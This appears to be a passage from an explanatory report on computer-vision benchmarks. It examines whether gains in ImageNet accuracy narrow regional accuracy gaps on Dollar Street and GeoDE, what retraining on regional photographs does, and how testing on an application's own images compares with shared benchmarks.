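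Gains on ImageNet carried over only partly to Dollar Street. A 10-point increase in ImageNet accuracy was associated with an increase of 5.3 points on Dollar Street, compared with 11.8 on ImageNetV2 and an average of about 14 on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNetV2 is the fairer comparison because the average includes two sets of drawings and other renditions, and web-trained models have seen such images in training. Accuracy on Dollar Street still improved less than half as fast as on ImageNetV2.

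The gap between regions didn't close either. The table gives it in percentage points.

| Model | Gap on Dollar Street | Gap on GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, average | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| Best CLIP model | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.2 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| Vision transformer | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| The same, last layer retrained on Dollar Street | 5.5 | 1.6 |

Richards and colleagues report that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled, from 5.4 points for the least accurate models to 19.1 for the best. Some of that growth is expected, because a model that recognises very little can't have a large gap. Suppose the odds of a correct answer in Europe are always twice those in Africa. A model with 10% accuracy in Europe would have 5.3% in Africa, a gap of 4.7 points. A model with 50% in Europe would have 33.3% in Africa, a gap of 16.7 points. The gap would more than triple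 even though the ratio of the odds stayed the same.

In that example, accuracy rises about 1.4 times as fast in Europe as in Africa. The actual ratio on Dollar Street was almost 2, so the disadvantage probably did grow there. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in the two regions, and the gap was not smaller for better ImageNet models, nor was it consistently larger. It is safer to conclude that progress on ImageNet did not narrow the regional gap.

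Part of the gap between Europe and Africa may also come from income, because Dollar Street covers households at different income levels. Separating the effects of income and region would require comparing households with similar incomes in different regions, or rich and poor households in the same region.

More training data and larger models didn't reduce the gap, but the results varied too much to show that the gap grew. Of five training methods meant to improve ResNet-50, only AugMix reduced the gap on both GeoDE and Dollar Street, and only by 1 to 2 points. DINOv2, trained on curated data, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are not estimates for the multimodal language models of 2026.

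### Training on regional photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether photographs from a region improve recognition there. They started with 38,353 ImageNet images and replaced some with GeoDE photographs from one region, keeping the total and the class balance the same. Performance on "spices", "waste container" and "cleaning equipment" improved greatly in every region.

Because the total stayed fixed, the improvement can't come from having more images. But the new training photographs were collected the same way as the test photographs, as the team acknowledges, so the network may partly have learned what GeoDE's pictures are like. Testing on a separately collected dataset reduces this problem. Richards and colleagues report that retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ImageNet and GeoDE also improved its results on one such dataset, Dollar Street.

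Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on Dollar Street, which cut the accuracy gap between regions by about two thirds on both Dollar Street and GeoDE. Average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8% on Dollar Street and from 65.4% to 77.0% on the GeoDE classes they tested.

The 53-point rise on Dollar Street is too large for geography alone to explain. Since only the last layer was replaced, the network must already have had features that distinguished most of these objects. Much of the original failure probably came from a mismatch between ImageNet's classes and Dollar Street's, which the new layer corrected. The mismatch could also have contributed to the original gap, if ImageNet's version of a class fits European homes better.

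Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the smaller gap. If Europe was as far above the average on Dollar Street as Africa was below it, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high for Europe as for Africa before retraining, and about 1.4 times as high afterward. The improvement on GeoDE is even more convincing, because the retraining used none of its photographs.

It is unclear how much the regional variety contributed, because the comparison is with a network that was not retrained. Any set of household photographs labelled with the right classes might have provided part of the benefit. Retraining another copy on the same number of European photographs would show how much the other regions add. The method also covers only the few dozen classes in these datasets. Richards and colleagues therefore present it as a reason to build large, geographically balanced training sets, not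 as a finished solution.

### A shared test or data from the intended use

If ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to performance in an application, the obvious alternative is to test on the application's own images. In the terms Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from validity theory, this requires fewer assumptions, because nobody has to argue that accuracy on photos of dogs and teapots predicts accuracy on retinal images. There must still be enough test images, and they must be a fair sample of the images the model will be used on.

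That can be expensive. To estimate an accuracy *p* to within ±*d* with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent images. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 2 points, that is about 1,540. Someone who wants the same precision for each of six regions needs over 9,000. For eye scans, clinicians have to provide the labels.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A camera trap takes a burst of pictures when an animal walks past, so 1,540 frames may show only a few hundred animals at a handful of sites. The score would then be much less certain than the formula implies, and it could be badly wrong for a new site.

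The other drawback is that scores become harder to compare. If every laboratory used only its own images, nobody could tell whether a high score came from a good method or an easy test. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace shared benchmarks back to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted common tasks with public training data and unseen test data to check researchers' grand promises.

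Researchers can keep some of that comparability by sharing several application datasets. Fang and colleagues suggest using the average over their six tasks as a benchmark. For five of the six, a network's average performance on the other application datasets helped predict its result even after they controlled for its ImageNet accuracy. The exception was the satellite dataset, on which nearly every network was close to perfect. Application datasets therefore have something in common that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure, although a model with a good average can still fail on the one task a user cares about.

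*LOVM* (2023) studies how users with no labelled images can choose between image-text models using only written information about the task. Ranking models by ImageNet score gives the same order for every task, even when their true order changes. Rankings that also used text features followed some of those changes, so they may be useful for drawing up a shortlist.

A modest set of the user's own images is usually worth collecting for the final choice of model. It only needs to reveal differences in accuracy large enough to matter for the job, not measure each model's accuracy to within a point. Researchers who propose a general method have a stronger reason to keep using shared tests, but the flat trends above 70% suggest that ImageNet shouldn't be the only one.
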